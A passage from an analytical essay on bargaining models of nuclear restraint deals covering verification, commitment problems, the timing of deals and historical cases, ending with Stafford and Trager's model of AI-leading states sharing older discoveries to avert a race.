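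The parties to a deal can also ban something that is easy to see. Plants that produce the material for a bomb are large and few, whereas the work of turning that material into a weapon is small and looks much like testing conventional explosives. A deal that covers the plants needs less intrusive inspection than one that covers the weapons work. This approach works less well for technologies with no necessary step that is as easy to see. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, and hidden AI research would probably be harder too.

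A third possibility is to have an outside body do the monitoring and report only whether the builder is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both sides have to trust the body. The CIA's use of inspection teams to spy on Iraq gave other governments a reason to distrust such bodies.

Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, are more optimistic about inspections in general. They compared two games, one in which the payer can verify whether the builder has armed and one in which it cannot. Inspections led to peace without a weapon more often, and made the payer more willing to pay because it was less likely to waste its money. Benson and Wen suggest that this helps explain why almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members without nuclear weapons accept inspections.

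Their model leaves out the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, that what inspectors see could make the builder easier to attack. The two results can both be true if most countries have little to fear from inspectors and a few have a lot to fear. Those few are likely to include the hostile states that a payer most wants to restrain.

### What the payer does with what it learns

Better detection reduces the concession needed for restraint only to the extent that the payer's response would hurt the builder. Debs and Monteiro extended their model to many periods, with a concession in each, and found that the concession needed falls as detection improves. The table below shows the concessions their reasoning implies for the running example, where the weapon again takes one year to build. The last column assumes that the payer would lose 0.05 from a war instead of 0.15, which is just low enough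 to make a threat to attack believable.

| Chance that the payer notices in time | Price if it would only stop paying | Price if it would attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.27 | 0.20 |

If the payer would respond to secret building only by stopping its concessions, even perfect intelligence saves it little, because the builder loses just one year's payment before the weapon is ready. If the payer would attack, a 50% chance of discovery is enough to lower the price to 0.20, so the payer pays nothing extra for restraint.

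Debs and Monteiro note that concessions make preventive war more attractive to the state making them, since a successful war would remove the danger and end the concessions. They found that this incentive to attack can rule out a deal even between very patient states.

Experience with Russia suggests that monitoring can be useful even if it does not prevent every violation. Russia has broken several arms control agreements, but according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, American verification and timely responses helped keep it from gaining a clear military advantage. This record is less reassuring for a deal meant to prevent a first weapon. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of zero warheads needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a state with none gains far more from cheating.

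The payer can set the size and timing of its instalments according to how much warning it expects of secret building. If it pays in oil, it cannot recover what it delivered before discovering a hidden plant, but with monthly deliveries it will have paid at most a month ahead, rather than up to a year ahead with annual ones. A power reactor given as payment will, once finished, keep producing electricity whatever inspectors find, although the payer can still withhold fuel and spare parts that the paid state cannot get elsewhere.

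## Whether the paying state will keep paying

Paying in instalments protects the payer against cheating, but it leaves the builder dependent on future payments. In the running example, if the builder lost the ability to build, the payer could cut its offer from 0.30 a year to 0.20 without penalty. Spaniel argues that a payer in this position would like to promise further concessions but "will renege once proliferation is no longer an option".

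### When the chance to build is about to disappear

Suppose both states know that the builder can start a weapon this year but not next year, perhaps because its only foreign supplier is about to stop selling to it. The payer offers x this year. From next year on it will offer 0.20, whatever it promises now. In yearly terms, the builder's choices are worth:

- accepting: 0.1x + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 + 0.1x
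- building: 0.1(x − 0.9) + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.27 + 0.1x

The builder keeps x whether or not it builds, so building is better by 0.09 a year, even if the payer hands over the entire good this year. The payer therefore offers nothing and the builder builds, although a lasting restraint deal would have left both better off.

The risk of losing the ability to build harms a deal less than the certainty of losing it. If the builder has a 10 percent chance each year of losing that ability, it will want about 0.41 a year to hold back. The payer can accept this price because it will save money if the builder loses the ability. Once the yearly chance passes 37.5 percent, no price is acceptable to both sides.

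A deal with a known last year fails for the same reason. Suppose the two states know that they will stop bargaining after twenty years. In the example, a weapon brings the builder an extra 0.20 a year and takes seven years to cover its build cost of 0.9. When only six years of use remain, building is no longer worthwhile, so the payer can safely stop paying for restraint. A year earlier, the builder knows that the payments are about to end, so it builds. The year before that, it expects to build the next year anyway, so it does better to start at once and have the weapon sooner. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the builder starts in the first year.

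### Why a demand for total dismantlement can backfire

A payer that worries about secret building will want the builder to destroy its plants for good, so the agreement itself would end the builder's opportunity to build. Whichever side acts first risks being cheated, because the builder can take the payment and build anyway, and the payer can refuse to pay once the plants are gone.

Partial dismantlement makes a restart more expensive but leaves it possible. The table shows how much the paying state would still have reason to pay afterwards.

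| Cost of restarting | Yearly payment the payer has reason to keep making |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1.35 | 0.25 |
| 1.80 or more | 0.20, with nothing for restraint |

A builder that dismantles completely gives up 0.10 a year from next year on, which is worth 0.9 today. If the two sides could exchange the money for the plants all at once, an extra payment of 0.9 would compensate the builder in full and cost the payer no more than the yearly payments it replaced. They rarely can, because large plants take a long time to dismantle, and much of what a builder wants, such as open trade or freedom from attack, only has value if it lasts.

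### The Soviet bomb

A window can also close because the payer becomes readier to fight. In the running example, the payer would not attack to stop the weapon, because it would lose 0.18 a year by waiting, which is less than the two sides' combined war cost of 0.25. Suppose the payer is still recovering from an earlier war, and its war cost will fall next year from 0.15 to 0.05. The combined cost will then be 0.15, so the payer will be willing to attack at the first sign of construction and won't need to pay for restraint. A builder that foresees this should build now.

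Spaniel used this reasoning to explain the Soviet bomb in a 2015 paper on war exhaustion, and restated it in a 2019 book chapter, *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*. After the Second World War, the United States was too weary to attack the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders could expect the weariness to pass. Any concessions they accepted for not building nuclear weapons might then have stopped. So they built while it was safe, and tested a bomb in August 1949.

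There is good evidence that an attack was unlikely in those years. *The Evolution of Stalin's Postwar Perception of External Threat*, a study of documents from Stalin's archive, quotes him telling a visitor in January 1946 that if any great power went to war with a former ally, its government would collapse, because "people are sick of waging war". The military balance also discouraged an attack. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a history of the American atomic monopoly, reports that the United States had nine atomic weapons in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, and only 30 to 35 bombers that could deliver them. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months. By 1949 the American stockpile had reached 170 weapons, so a Soviet government that waited would have faced a more dangerous rival.

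Bas and Coe think Washington believed it had time, which is a reason to doubt this reading. American intelligence expected the first Soviet test around 1953. When Washington decided to rearm, after the Soviet test and the outbreak of war in Korea, it needed only two years, and it could have done the same in 1946. Its lack of preparation could therefore mean either that it would not fight or that it was putting off the expense.

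The evidence about Soviet motives is weaker still. In 1945 Stalin thought the Soviet Union could avoid another war for 10 to 15 years, which doesn't suggest that he was racing to finish before an attack. Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin ordered a crash program two weeks after Hiroshima and feared that the United States would use its bomb to put pressure on him. That fear would have given him a reason to build even if he expected the United States to remain just as willing to fight. The closing window is plausibly part of the explanation, but the case does not show that a lasting American promise would have stopped the program.

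### The assurance dilemma

A builder may fear that the payer will punish it even after it complies, which would be worse than a missed payment. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. A state that makes a threat has to convince its target that it will punish defiance and that it won't punish compliance, but steps that make the threat more believable tend to make the assurance less believable. Great strength, for instance, makes a state's threats more believable but also lets it easily punish a target that has given in. The book is mainly about threats, but its argument applies to restraint deals because many of them include relief from sanctions.

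Extra pressure can backfire. Suppose that building is worth 0.09 a year more to the builder than abstaining, as in the closing-window example, and that sanctions lower its payoff by 0.15 a year. The payer promises to lift them if the builder gives up its program. The builder will comply if it thinks the payer is at least 60 percent likely to keep this promise. If the payer doubles the sanctions, 30 percent is enough.

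To double its sanctions, the paying state may have to bring in its legislature and several allies, each of which can later block relief. If the builder then thinks the chance of relief is 25 percent instead of 70 percent, it will defy the harsher sanctions even though it would have given in to the milder ones.

States that comply with a demand still fear being punished, although many theorists have assumed that this would not happen because such punishment burdens the punisher and looks pointless. Pauly gives several reasons for the fear. The other side may have wanted war from the start and used talks as cover, as Japan did in 1941 after it had decided to fight the United States. It may also have attached several demands to one penalty. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders saw little point in joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they expected sanctions over apartheid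 to continue whatever they did about their nuclear program.

A concession can also reveal misdeeds that lead the other side to demand more. In the 1990s, Iraq tried to admit only what it thought its opponents already knew about its weapons programs. Saddam Hussein eventually concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. He told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He therefore had a motive for obstructing inspectors besides fear for his own safety.

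*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a survey experiment that tested part of this argument by asking Americans to respond to demands from China in an invented dispute. When the scenario made China more powerful, respondents found its threats more believable and its assurances less believable. A history of restraint made the assurances more convincing. The results support the claim that power itself makes a promise of restraint harder to believe, though citizens of a superpower may not think like the rulers of a weak state under sanctions.

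Targets do sometimes take the risk. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear programs with economic or military threats, and finds that 15 produced some concession. This is a generous measure of success because it includes partial or temporary concessions. Still, it suggests that an assurance can work even if it isn't certain to be kept, especially when the alternative is painful.

### Making the promise stronger

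A builder that keeps some nuclear latency can restart building if the payer stops paying. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a new government in the paying state will end the payments for good. Because the builder could then restart, it will want about 0.33 a year to hold back, only slightly more than before. If the yearly chance rises above one in six, the builder will want more than 0.36, which is the most the payer would give. Frequent changes of government can therefore prevent a deal even if the current leaders are sincere.

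Keeping more latency does not always help the builder. In Pauly's summary of Volpe's work, a state needs enough latency to make its threat to build believable, but a state with too much cannot convince others that it will stop short of a bomb. Latency also gives little protection against a payer that would rather attack than resume its payments.

Phased exchange divides the deal into steps so that neither side risks much at once. In the example, the builder could raise its cost of restarting from 0.90 to 1.35 in return for a one-time payment of 0.45, and then to 1.80 for another 0.45. The payer has good reason to make the first payment. If it refused, the builder could still restart, and an armed builder would cost the payer 0.40 a year instead of 0.25, a loss worth 1.35 in total.

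The threat of a restart gives the payer no reason to make the second payment, because by then the builder would gain nothing by restarting. The builder should either insist on receiving the last payment in advance or leave the last step undone. Phasing also prolongs the exchange, which makes elections and unrelated quarrels more likely to interrupt it.

Approval by the paying state's legislature can make a promise harder for the next leader to drop. But the legislature can also reject the promise, or impose new penalties for other reasons. Pauly describes how the Reagan administration tried to separate South Africa's nuclear program from the dispute over apartheid, until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions. Keeping the issues apart would have made a nuclear deal easier, but it would also have reduced the pressure to end apartheid, and many members of Congress rightly thought that ending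 apartheid mattered more.

*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, credits a 2015 American law with keeping Congress from blocking sanctions relief for Iran. The law left the president free to waive sanctions, and the next president reimposed them in 2018. Congress had meanwhile made sanctions on Russia harder for a president to lift. The chapter recommends giving sanctions an expiry date, so that they end unless the government renews them. This would help a builder that fears legislative deadlock, but would not stop a new government determined to renew the sanctions.

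A third party can hold a payment so that neither side has to trust the other with it. In August 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue from South Korean banks in exchange for five detainees, with Qatar overseeing the money. Iran released the prisoners in September, but before it could use any of the money, Hamas, which Iran supported, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again. A guarantor that depends on the payer may give way when the payer's priorities change. A more independent guarantor would be more reassuring, but few states have both the strength to resist a great power and a reason to do so for another country.

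Payments that are hard to undo reduce the risk that the paying state will go back on the deal. A state can refreeze a bank account, but to take back a completed power plant it would have to seize or destroy it. Such payments work best when the builder gives up something equally hard to recover at the same time. If the builder has not yet done its part, a payment that cannot be undone tempts it, as a lump sum would, to take the payment and break the deal.

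None of these arrangements helps much if the ruler expects the payer to seek regime change. Suppose a ruler who abstains faces a 2 percent chance each year of being overthrown by the payer and losing everything, while a ruler who builds faces no such risk. In the running example, the price of restraint rises from 0.30 to about 0.36, which is the most the payer would give. A one-in-six chance that the payments will stop would raise the price by the same amount.

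A paying state can stop demanding regime change, but it then has to convince the ruler that it no longer seeks it, and that its allies and later governments won't seek it either. In 2003 the United States and Britain worked hard to assure Muammar Qaddafi that they would not attack Libya if he gave up his weapons programs, but in 2011 their air forces helped overthrow him.

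## When in a program's life a deal can be made, and at what price

A promise of restraint is worth much more from a state that is months from a bomb than from one that has just begun looking for uranium. Bas and Coe concluded in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018) that deals are most likely early, when the program is rudimentary, or late, when the payer believes it is close to success. Deals are unlikely in between, which is surprising because a payer would seem to have steadily more reason to bargain as the weapon gets closer.

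### Why a deal needs a conflict to avoid

Bas and Coe also found that a deal is possible only if the alternative is damaging conflict, which includes sanctions as well as war.

The running example shows why, if we assume that the weapon costs nothing to build and that the payer would neither attack nor impose sanctions. Without a deal, the payer offers nothing while the builder works, and then concedes 0.40 a year. This outcome is worth 0.36 a year to the builder and 0.64 to the payer, which together make up the whole good. The builder wants at least 0.36 to abstain and the payer will give at most 0.36, so neither can gain from a deal. Even a payment of 0.36 would not secure restraint, because the builder could take it and build anyway.

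Spaniel's deals avoid this problem because they save the cost of building. If the program costs little, or the builder has already spent most of the money, the only gain left from a deal is avoiding the damage the two states would do to each other.

### Early deals, late deals and the gap between them

A few more changes to the example reproduce the pattern that Bas and Coe describe:

- Building still costs nothing, but it takes several years.
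- Sanctions cost the builder 0.10 a year for as long as it works openly on the weapon.
- The payer can follow an open program. If the builder works in secret during a deal, the payer has an even chance each year of noticing before that year's work is done.
- The payer would lose 0.05 from a war instead of 0.15.

With that lower war cost, the payer would attack a program one year from success, since war is worth 0.65 to it and letting the builder finish is worth 0.62. It would not attack a program five years from success, because it would get 0.68 even if it never stopped the program.

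The table shows the lowest yearly price at which the builder would keep its word and the most the payer would give. Both sides expect to make a late deal if they have not made one by the last year.

| Years of work left | Lowest price the builder would honor | Most the payer would give | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.262 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.270 | 0.277 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.285 | 0.001 |
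| 1 | 0.295 | 0.350 | 0.055 |

With five years of work left, a deal spares the builder four years of sanctions. With two years left, it spares only one, because the two sides will make the late deal the next year anyway. Almost any burden of negotiating, or any small misjudgment by either side, would cancel so small a gain. In the last year the gain from a deal grows again, because the alternative is then immediate war.

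The late deal requires the largest concessions, even though it carries the harshest penalty. Bas and Coe note that the state making the concessions can credibly threaten immediate conflict to enforce a late deal, but can back an early deal only with sanctions. The late deal still requires more because a builder with one year of work left has an even chance of finishing in secret. A builder with five years left has about a 3 percent chance, because it would have to escape notice five years in a row.

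The late deal would not work without the threat of attack. If the builder had only sanctions to fear in the last year of its program, it would want about 0.38 a year to hold back, nearly as much as the finished weapon would bring.

Real programs advance unpredictably. In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, a dissertation that includes a chapter written with Bas, Coe (2012) found that much of the change in the two states' behavior over time comes from when the program advances and when the payer finds out, rather than from changes in the cost of war or the value of the weapon. A new intelligence report may therefore be enough to bring about a deal after years of deadlock, even if neither government has changed its aims.

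### Holding out for the late offer

A state that expects a generous offer later has less reason to accept a modest one now. Bas and Coe conclude that a state will refuse an early deal and continue its program if it foresees a late one. The dissertation suggests that some states invest in a program as much to get a better deal as to get the weapon.

Sanctions make waiting unattractive to the builder. If they took only 0.01 a year from the builder instead of 0.10, a builder with five years of work left would want at least 0.265 to keep its word. The payer would still give no more than 0.262, since it too can wait for the late deal. No offer would satisfy both sides with four, three or two years left either, so they would wait until the last year, when the payer has to give the most and a failure to agree means war.

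The payer would do better if it could rule out a late deal. In the example with the stronger sanctions, a builder five years from success would then face only four years of sanctions and an attack if it continued, which is worth about 0.17 a year to it. Its present strength already earns it 0.20, so it would give up the program without payment. But a promise never to pay late is hard to believe, because the payer will want to break it in the last year, when a late deal is worth about 0.71 to the payer and war is worth 0.65.

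This is a commitment problem on the payer's side because the builder doubts that the payer can resist paying. It differs from the problem of a payer that stops paying. A government that has publicly refused to reward weapons programs may be somewhat more believable, because its leaders would look foolish if they gave in. But that also makes it harder for them to accept a late deal that would prevent a war.

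The dissertation describes a related difficulty with military strength. If the United States acquires new forces that let it attack a nuclear program with smaller losses, other states have less reason to start programs, but the United States also has less reason to offer them concessions. Earlier theories could not predict which effect would be stronger.

In the example, whether a lower war cost helps the payer get a deal depends on where that cost starts. Cutting it from 0.15 to 0.05 makes the payer's threat to attack believable, which makes the late deal possible. Cutting it again, from 0.05 to zero, lowers the most the payer would pay in the last year from 0.35 to 0.30, just above the 0.295 the builder wants. If the payer's chance of noticing secret work then fell from 50 to 45 percent, the builder would want 0.305 and the two would go to war. A very low war cost can therefore prevent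 a late deal, though a builder that foresaw this might never start.

### What the historical record can show

Bas and Coe tested these predictions against the history of deals over states' nuclear programs and found support for them. But only 33 countries have ever reached even partial latency, by the Peace Research Institute Oslo review's count, so how a researcher classifies a few cases could matter a great deal.

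Offers are hard to classify as early or late because the theory depends on how close the payer thinks the program is to completion. An offer to the Soviet Union in 1948 would have come late in the actual program, but Washington, which did not expect a test until about 1953, would have placed it somewhere in the middle.

The two best-known bargains, with North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015, both seem to have come late, since each state already had much of what it needed to make bomb material. They fit the theory, but late deals are also easier to notice. An early deal may be little more than a reactor sale with conditions attached, which a researcher could easily miss. The claim that builders hold out for better terms is even harder to check, because a government that turns down an early offer has no reason to admit that it is waiting for a larger one.

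A 2017 Carnegie Endowment article on buying out allies' nuclear programs argues instead that inducements are likely to succeed only at the earliest stage of technical development. This may be compatible with Bas and Coe's position, because their late deals depend on the threat of an attack, which few allies would believe. The payer may only be able to threaten an ally with sanctions and the withdrawal of protection, so it has good reason to act early.

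### Whether states closer to a bomb get more

Spaniel's model also implies that the payer should offer a more advanced builder more, because finishing the weapon would cost it less. But once the remaining cost is low enough, the payer in the model makes no offer and the builder finishes the weapon.

Researchers need a measure of how close a country is to a bomb before they can test whether closeness brings influence. Earlier work often counted how many of the relevant resources and capabilities a country had. Smith and Spaniel (2020) object that a count treats every item as equally informative and ignores measurement error. For instance, having uranium and being able to enrich it would each add one point, although the ability to enrich is a much stronger sign that a country could build a bomb.

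A statistical model treats a country's nuclear proficiency as not directly observable and estimates it from observable indicators, such as uranium and metallurgical skill. It also estimates from the data how much each indicator reveals about proficiency. Later studies can account for the uncertainty in each estimate. A public copy of the results, *v_clear_df*, has 8,086 rows, each covering one country in one year.

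Spaniel's chapter "Does Nuclear Proficiency Induce Compliance?" uses proficiency to study military disputes. It examines reciprocation, meaning whether a state that faces a military threat, a show of force or an attack responds with military action of its own. A state that does not respond this way may have decided to give way. If the ability to build a weapon brings concessions, states should be more willing to give way to proficient opponents, and Spaniel presents the results as evidence that it does.

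This is indirect support for the theory of restraint deals. A state can decline to fight back without conceding anything, perhaps because the incident was trivial. Proficient countries also tend to be rich and well armed, so others have reasons to avoid fighting them that are unrelated to a future bomb. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but are unlikely to remove it. Even if proficient states get their way more often in disputes, the finding doesn't show that anyone made concessions in exchange for their restraint, or how large those concessions were.

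Spaniel also ran a version of the test that allows the effect of proficiency to change direction as proficiency rises. This check is sensible because his model predicts that payments rise and then stop. But it cannot show whether deals are rare in the middle of a program, because a state could have great influence in disputes at a stage when it and its rival cannot agree on a restraint deal.

### Where the two theories disagree

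Both theories tie the price of restraint to what the program is worth to the builder, so both expect the payer to have to offer more as the program advances. They differ on what a deal saves. Spaniel focuses on the remaining cost of building, which is greatest at the start and shrinks as the builder spends the money, while Bas and Coe focus on the cost of conflict, which is greatest when the payer is ready to attack. In a single program, a deal at the start could save the cost of building, and a deal at the end could prevent a war.

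Spaniel's predictions conflict most clearly with Bas and Coe's when an attack is likely. In Spaniel's account, the state seeking restraint can then rely on the threat of attack and concede nothing, while Bas and Coe expect the most generous deals.

The difference comes mostly from what the payer can see. Spaniel's basic model assumes that the payer notices construction in time to stop it. If the payer in the late-deal example were certain to notice the last year's work, the builder's price would fall from 0.295 to 0.20, and the payer would again pay nothing for restraint. When the payer might miss the work, it has to offer a payment as well as make a threat. Bas and Coe's assumption that the payer might miss the work fits most real programs better, because governments try hard to hide them.

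The theories also disagree about delay. In Spaniel's basic model, the payer makes its offer at once and the builder accepts, so a deal that follows a long program needs another explanation, such as a payer that misjudged the cost of building. Bas and Coe expect such delays even when both sides understand the situation well, because the builder is waiting for a better offer.

If a payer would never attack or impose sanctions, Spaniel's model still allows a deal when building is expensive enough, but Bas and Coe's does not. Friendly governments come closest to this case, though even they can usually threaten to withhold something the builder wants, such as reactor fuel or military protection. They are therefore an imperfect test of the models, because it is hard to tell whether the builder held back to save the expense of a program or to avoid losing that support.

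## Paying with technology instead of money

Technology can be worth a great deal to the builder and cost the payer little, but it can also make the weapon cheaper to build. A payer that supplies reactor fuel can stop the shipments if the builder breaks the deal, but it cannot take back what the builder's engineers have learned from running the reactor, some of which may help them make a bomb.

In the running example, aid that cut the build cost from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the lowest price of restraint from 0.30 a year to about 0.34. If the aid pushed the build cost below 0.36, the payer would do better to stop paying, and the builder would build.

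The aid can also serve as payment, but only if the payer can withdraw it. Suppose it gives the builder electricity worth 0.10 a year. If the payer would cut off the fuel once the builder started work on the weapon, the electricity counts toward the builder's price of 0.34 a year, leaving about 0.24 to pay. If the electricity would continue regardless, the builder would still want the full 0.34 on top of it.

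### Concessions that strengthen the receiver

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied this problem with land as the payment. In his model, two states redivide a territory each period, and each division sets their odds of winning a war in the next. As long as each transfer shifts the odds only slightly, one side gains territory through a series of small demands, often called salami tactics.

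Suppose a state's chance of victory equals its share of the territory and δ is 0.9. Suppose also that a war would do 1.5 in total damage to the side giving ground, which is the payer's 0.15 a year in the running example. If land had no effect on power, the other side could demand an extra 0.15 of the territory at once. Because land does affect power, it can get only 0.015 each period. The losing side resists large demands because it fears a stronger rival, but it keeps granting small ones until it has no territory left.

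This does not always happen. If extra land changes the odds of victory only a little, the transfers stop at a roughly even division, but if it changes them a lot, the state that starts out weaker loses nearly everything. A concession that would make the odds jump, such as a mountain pass, leads to war only if the receiver would rather fight than live with the present division forever.

Technology can shift power gradually or suddenly. Training a few physicists changes little, but a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, can take a state most of the way to bomb material in one step. Fearon's result suggests offering training but withholding the plants. But the comparison with land is imperfect, because a state that shares knowledge still has it and loses the advantage of being the only one that does.

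### A deal to share older discoveries

In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft from July 2022, Stafford and Trager (2022) asked whether a state that leads in AI could keep a rival out of the race by sharing knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and helps its members with civilian nuclear technology.

In their model the payer starts some steps of knowledge ahead of the builder, and this lead is the capability gap. Each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1. The rest works as follows:

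- Research has a fixed chance of producing a discovery, which moves the state forward one step.
- The two states split the benefit of any step they have both reached. A state that is alone in reaching a step keeps the whole benefit.
- Research also carries a risk of an accident that hurts both states.
- Each discovery that goes beyond what either state knows has a fixed chance of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on the winner gains something every period and the loser loses something.

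Under the deal, the builder does no research. Whenever the payer makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so its lead stays the same. The payer keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the payer withholds a discovery it owes, or the builder does any research, both states race from then on.

The payer is then certain to win, and the builder gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also face fewer accidents, because only the payer experiments and the builder receives only what the payer has already tested.

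### Why the gap can be too small or too large

Stafford and Trager give an example in which δ is 0.95, research succeeds 40 percent of the time, and each new discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The winner gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period, and each period of research by either state causes both an expected loss of 0.25 from accidents. With these numbers, a deal is possible only when the gap is two steps.

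The table shows the model's values for each state, totaled over all future periods and measured in units of one period's research cost. They exclude income from knowledge the states already have. The payer's values apply just after it has made a discovery, when it must decide whether to share it.

| Gap in steps | Builder's chance of winning a race | Builder: race | Builder: deal | Payer: withhold and race | Payer: share | Result |
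|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1.7 | −2.4 | 23.7 | 26.8 | Builder refuses |
| 2 | 24% | −4.7 | −2.4 | 26.0 | 26.8 | Deal |
| 3 | 17% | −8.2 | −2.4 | 27.3 | 26.8 | Payer refuses |

A builder one step behind has a good enough chance of overtaking the payer that it would rather race. If the builder is three or more steps behind, the payer is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. At two steps behind, the builder accepts the deal because racing would be worse. Its value from the deal is still negative, because it is certain to lose 4 a period once the breakthrough arrives.

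If losing the race lowered the loser's payoff by only 1 a period instead of 4, the builder would accept the deal at any gap, but the payer would always refuse because it would have less to fear from a race. Even with a lead of one step, the payer would get about 28.0 by withholding its discovery and 26.8 by sharing it. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier to reach, because they give the payer more reason to share its discovery in exchange for certainty.

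The pattern changes with the value of ordinary discoveries. If they are worth little, a builder that is far enough behind gives up without a concession. If they are worth a great deal, each state wants to keep researching and no deal is possible, whatever the gap between them. If accidents would do enough harm, the leading state may keep sharing technology however large its lead, to keep the builder from experimenting.

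Stafford and Trager leave open how governments would measure a step, so the two-step gap can't be read as a number of months. They suggest that the payer could hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule. The states would also have to know how far apart they are, and finding out could affect the race. In a later model, presented in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, information about rivals' capabilities has opposing effects on risk, and states that discover they are far apart compete less.

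The model also assumes that a builder can stop research for years and then restart at full speed. In practice, research teams break up and lose their skills. The builder's threat to resume racing, which gives the payer a reason to keep its promises, would then weaken even if the gap in knowledge stayed the same.

### Why cash payments can unravel

If the payer offers money and shares no technology, each discovery it makes widens its lead over the builder. With the numbers above, the builder's chance of winning a race falls from 24 percent when it is two steps behind to about 6 percent when it is six steps behind, and the most the payer would pay to prevent a race falls with it.

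In many cases, once the payer is far enough ahead, the builder would give up racing even without payment, so the payer would stop paying. When the payer is one discovery short of that lead, the builder expects the next discovery to end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The payer foresees this and stops paying one step earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the two never make the deal. A deal with a known last year fails in the same way, but here the payer's own progress determines when the payments would end.

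Much depends on how fast this progress comes. If the payer has a 40 percent chance of a discovery each period, the next one arrives after two and a half periods on average. If the chance is 2 percent, it takes fifty, and a builder one step from finishing may be content to collect the money until then. Stafford and Trager found that sharing technology works where cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off.

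They also found cases in which only cash works. When the builder is paid in cash, the gap between the two states can keep widening, which makes an unexpected event less likely to tempt the builder back into the race. The payer may therefore prefer cash because of the widening gap, which is also why the builder distrusts it. Letting the builder use AI systems without learning how they work, as some current proposals would, is similar to paying cash because the gap in knowledge can keep growing.

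### Hidden research and hidden discoveries

The basic model assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager relaxed this assumption in two extensions.

In one model, the builder can do research in secret while still receiving the payer's discoveries. Using the results would expose the research, and so would an accident. For some parameter values, the builder still gains by cheating, and a payer that expects this will not share its discoveries. For others, the builder complies even though the payer cannot check directly, because the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely or damaging. Some builders would hold back even with no risk of an accident, to save the cost of the research.

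In the other extension, the builder cannot see whether the payer has made a discovery, so the payer hands one over on a fixed schedule. An unlucky payer can run out of discoveries to transfer. If research succeeds 40 percent of the time and a transfer is due every three periods, the payer has about a 22 percent chance of discovering nothing between transfers. If this happened three times in a row, a payer two steps ahead would have nothing left to hand over. The builder could not tell this from cheating, so the deal would collapse. Such deals are still possible when discoveries are neither too frequent nor too rare, their benefits are moderate, and each has only a small chance of being the breakthrough.

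These results are encouraging for sharing deals, but in each extension only one state's conduct is hidden. Two real rivals would probably hide things from each other.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as an exchange

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected that the draft would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. In 1958, American intelligence had judged several of the objectors capable of building a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers especially wanted them to join.

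The final text, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, offered these states something in return. Under Article IV, all members promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and all have the right to take part in it. Article III requires that inspections not hamper members' economic or technological development. Article IV sets no amounts or deadlines, so a member could not easily show that a supplier had broken its promise.

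Scholars disagree about whether this was a real exchange. Dane Swango, whose argument Stafford and Trager discuss, holds that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons and was willing to share technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to winning over the states without nuclear weapons. Swango also records those states' argument that they could not join such an unequal system without getting something in return.

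Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whom they also cite, puts more weight on the period after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, when most major suppliers gave help only to states that joined nonproliferation agreements. This persuaded some states to join the treaty. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) describes how the conditions tightened further. In 1978 the United States limited nuclear exports to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, adopted the same condition in 1992.

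Swango and Gibbons could both be right, since they describe different periods. A promise of help can win votes for a treaty without making anyone comply with it. Help can make a state comply only if the state would lose it by staying out or cheating, and suppliers imposed that condition consistently only after 1974.

There is also some evidence of exchange in the IAEA's own aid, which covers medicine, agriculture and water as well as energy. Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* found that countries that did not share American policy preferences became more likely to receive this aid after they accepted tougher inspections, while countries closer to the United States did not. In 2006, the agency refused Iran's request for help with the safety of a research reactor. Iran applied again after it agreed to stricter inspections in 2015.

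Between 2004 and 2012 the aid averaged about $403,000 per country a year, far too little to compensate a country for giving up a bomb. Getmansky had no data on which countries applied and were turned down, so some of the pattern may reflect which countries applied. The aid may well reward a country for accepting more inspections, but it is unlikely to persuade a determined government to give up a weapon.

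Stafford and Trager think the negotiations fit their theory about the gap, because the superpowers made concessions when several states were close to a bomb, and most of the states that joined were not too close. But the fit is loose, because the superpowers already had the bomb, so there was no race to be first, and many of the states that joined also relied on an ally's protection.

### Whether civilian aid spread the bomb

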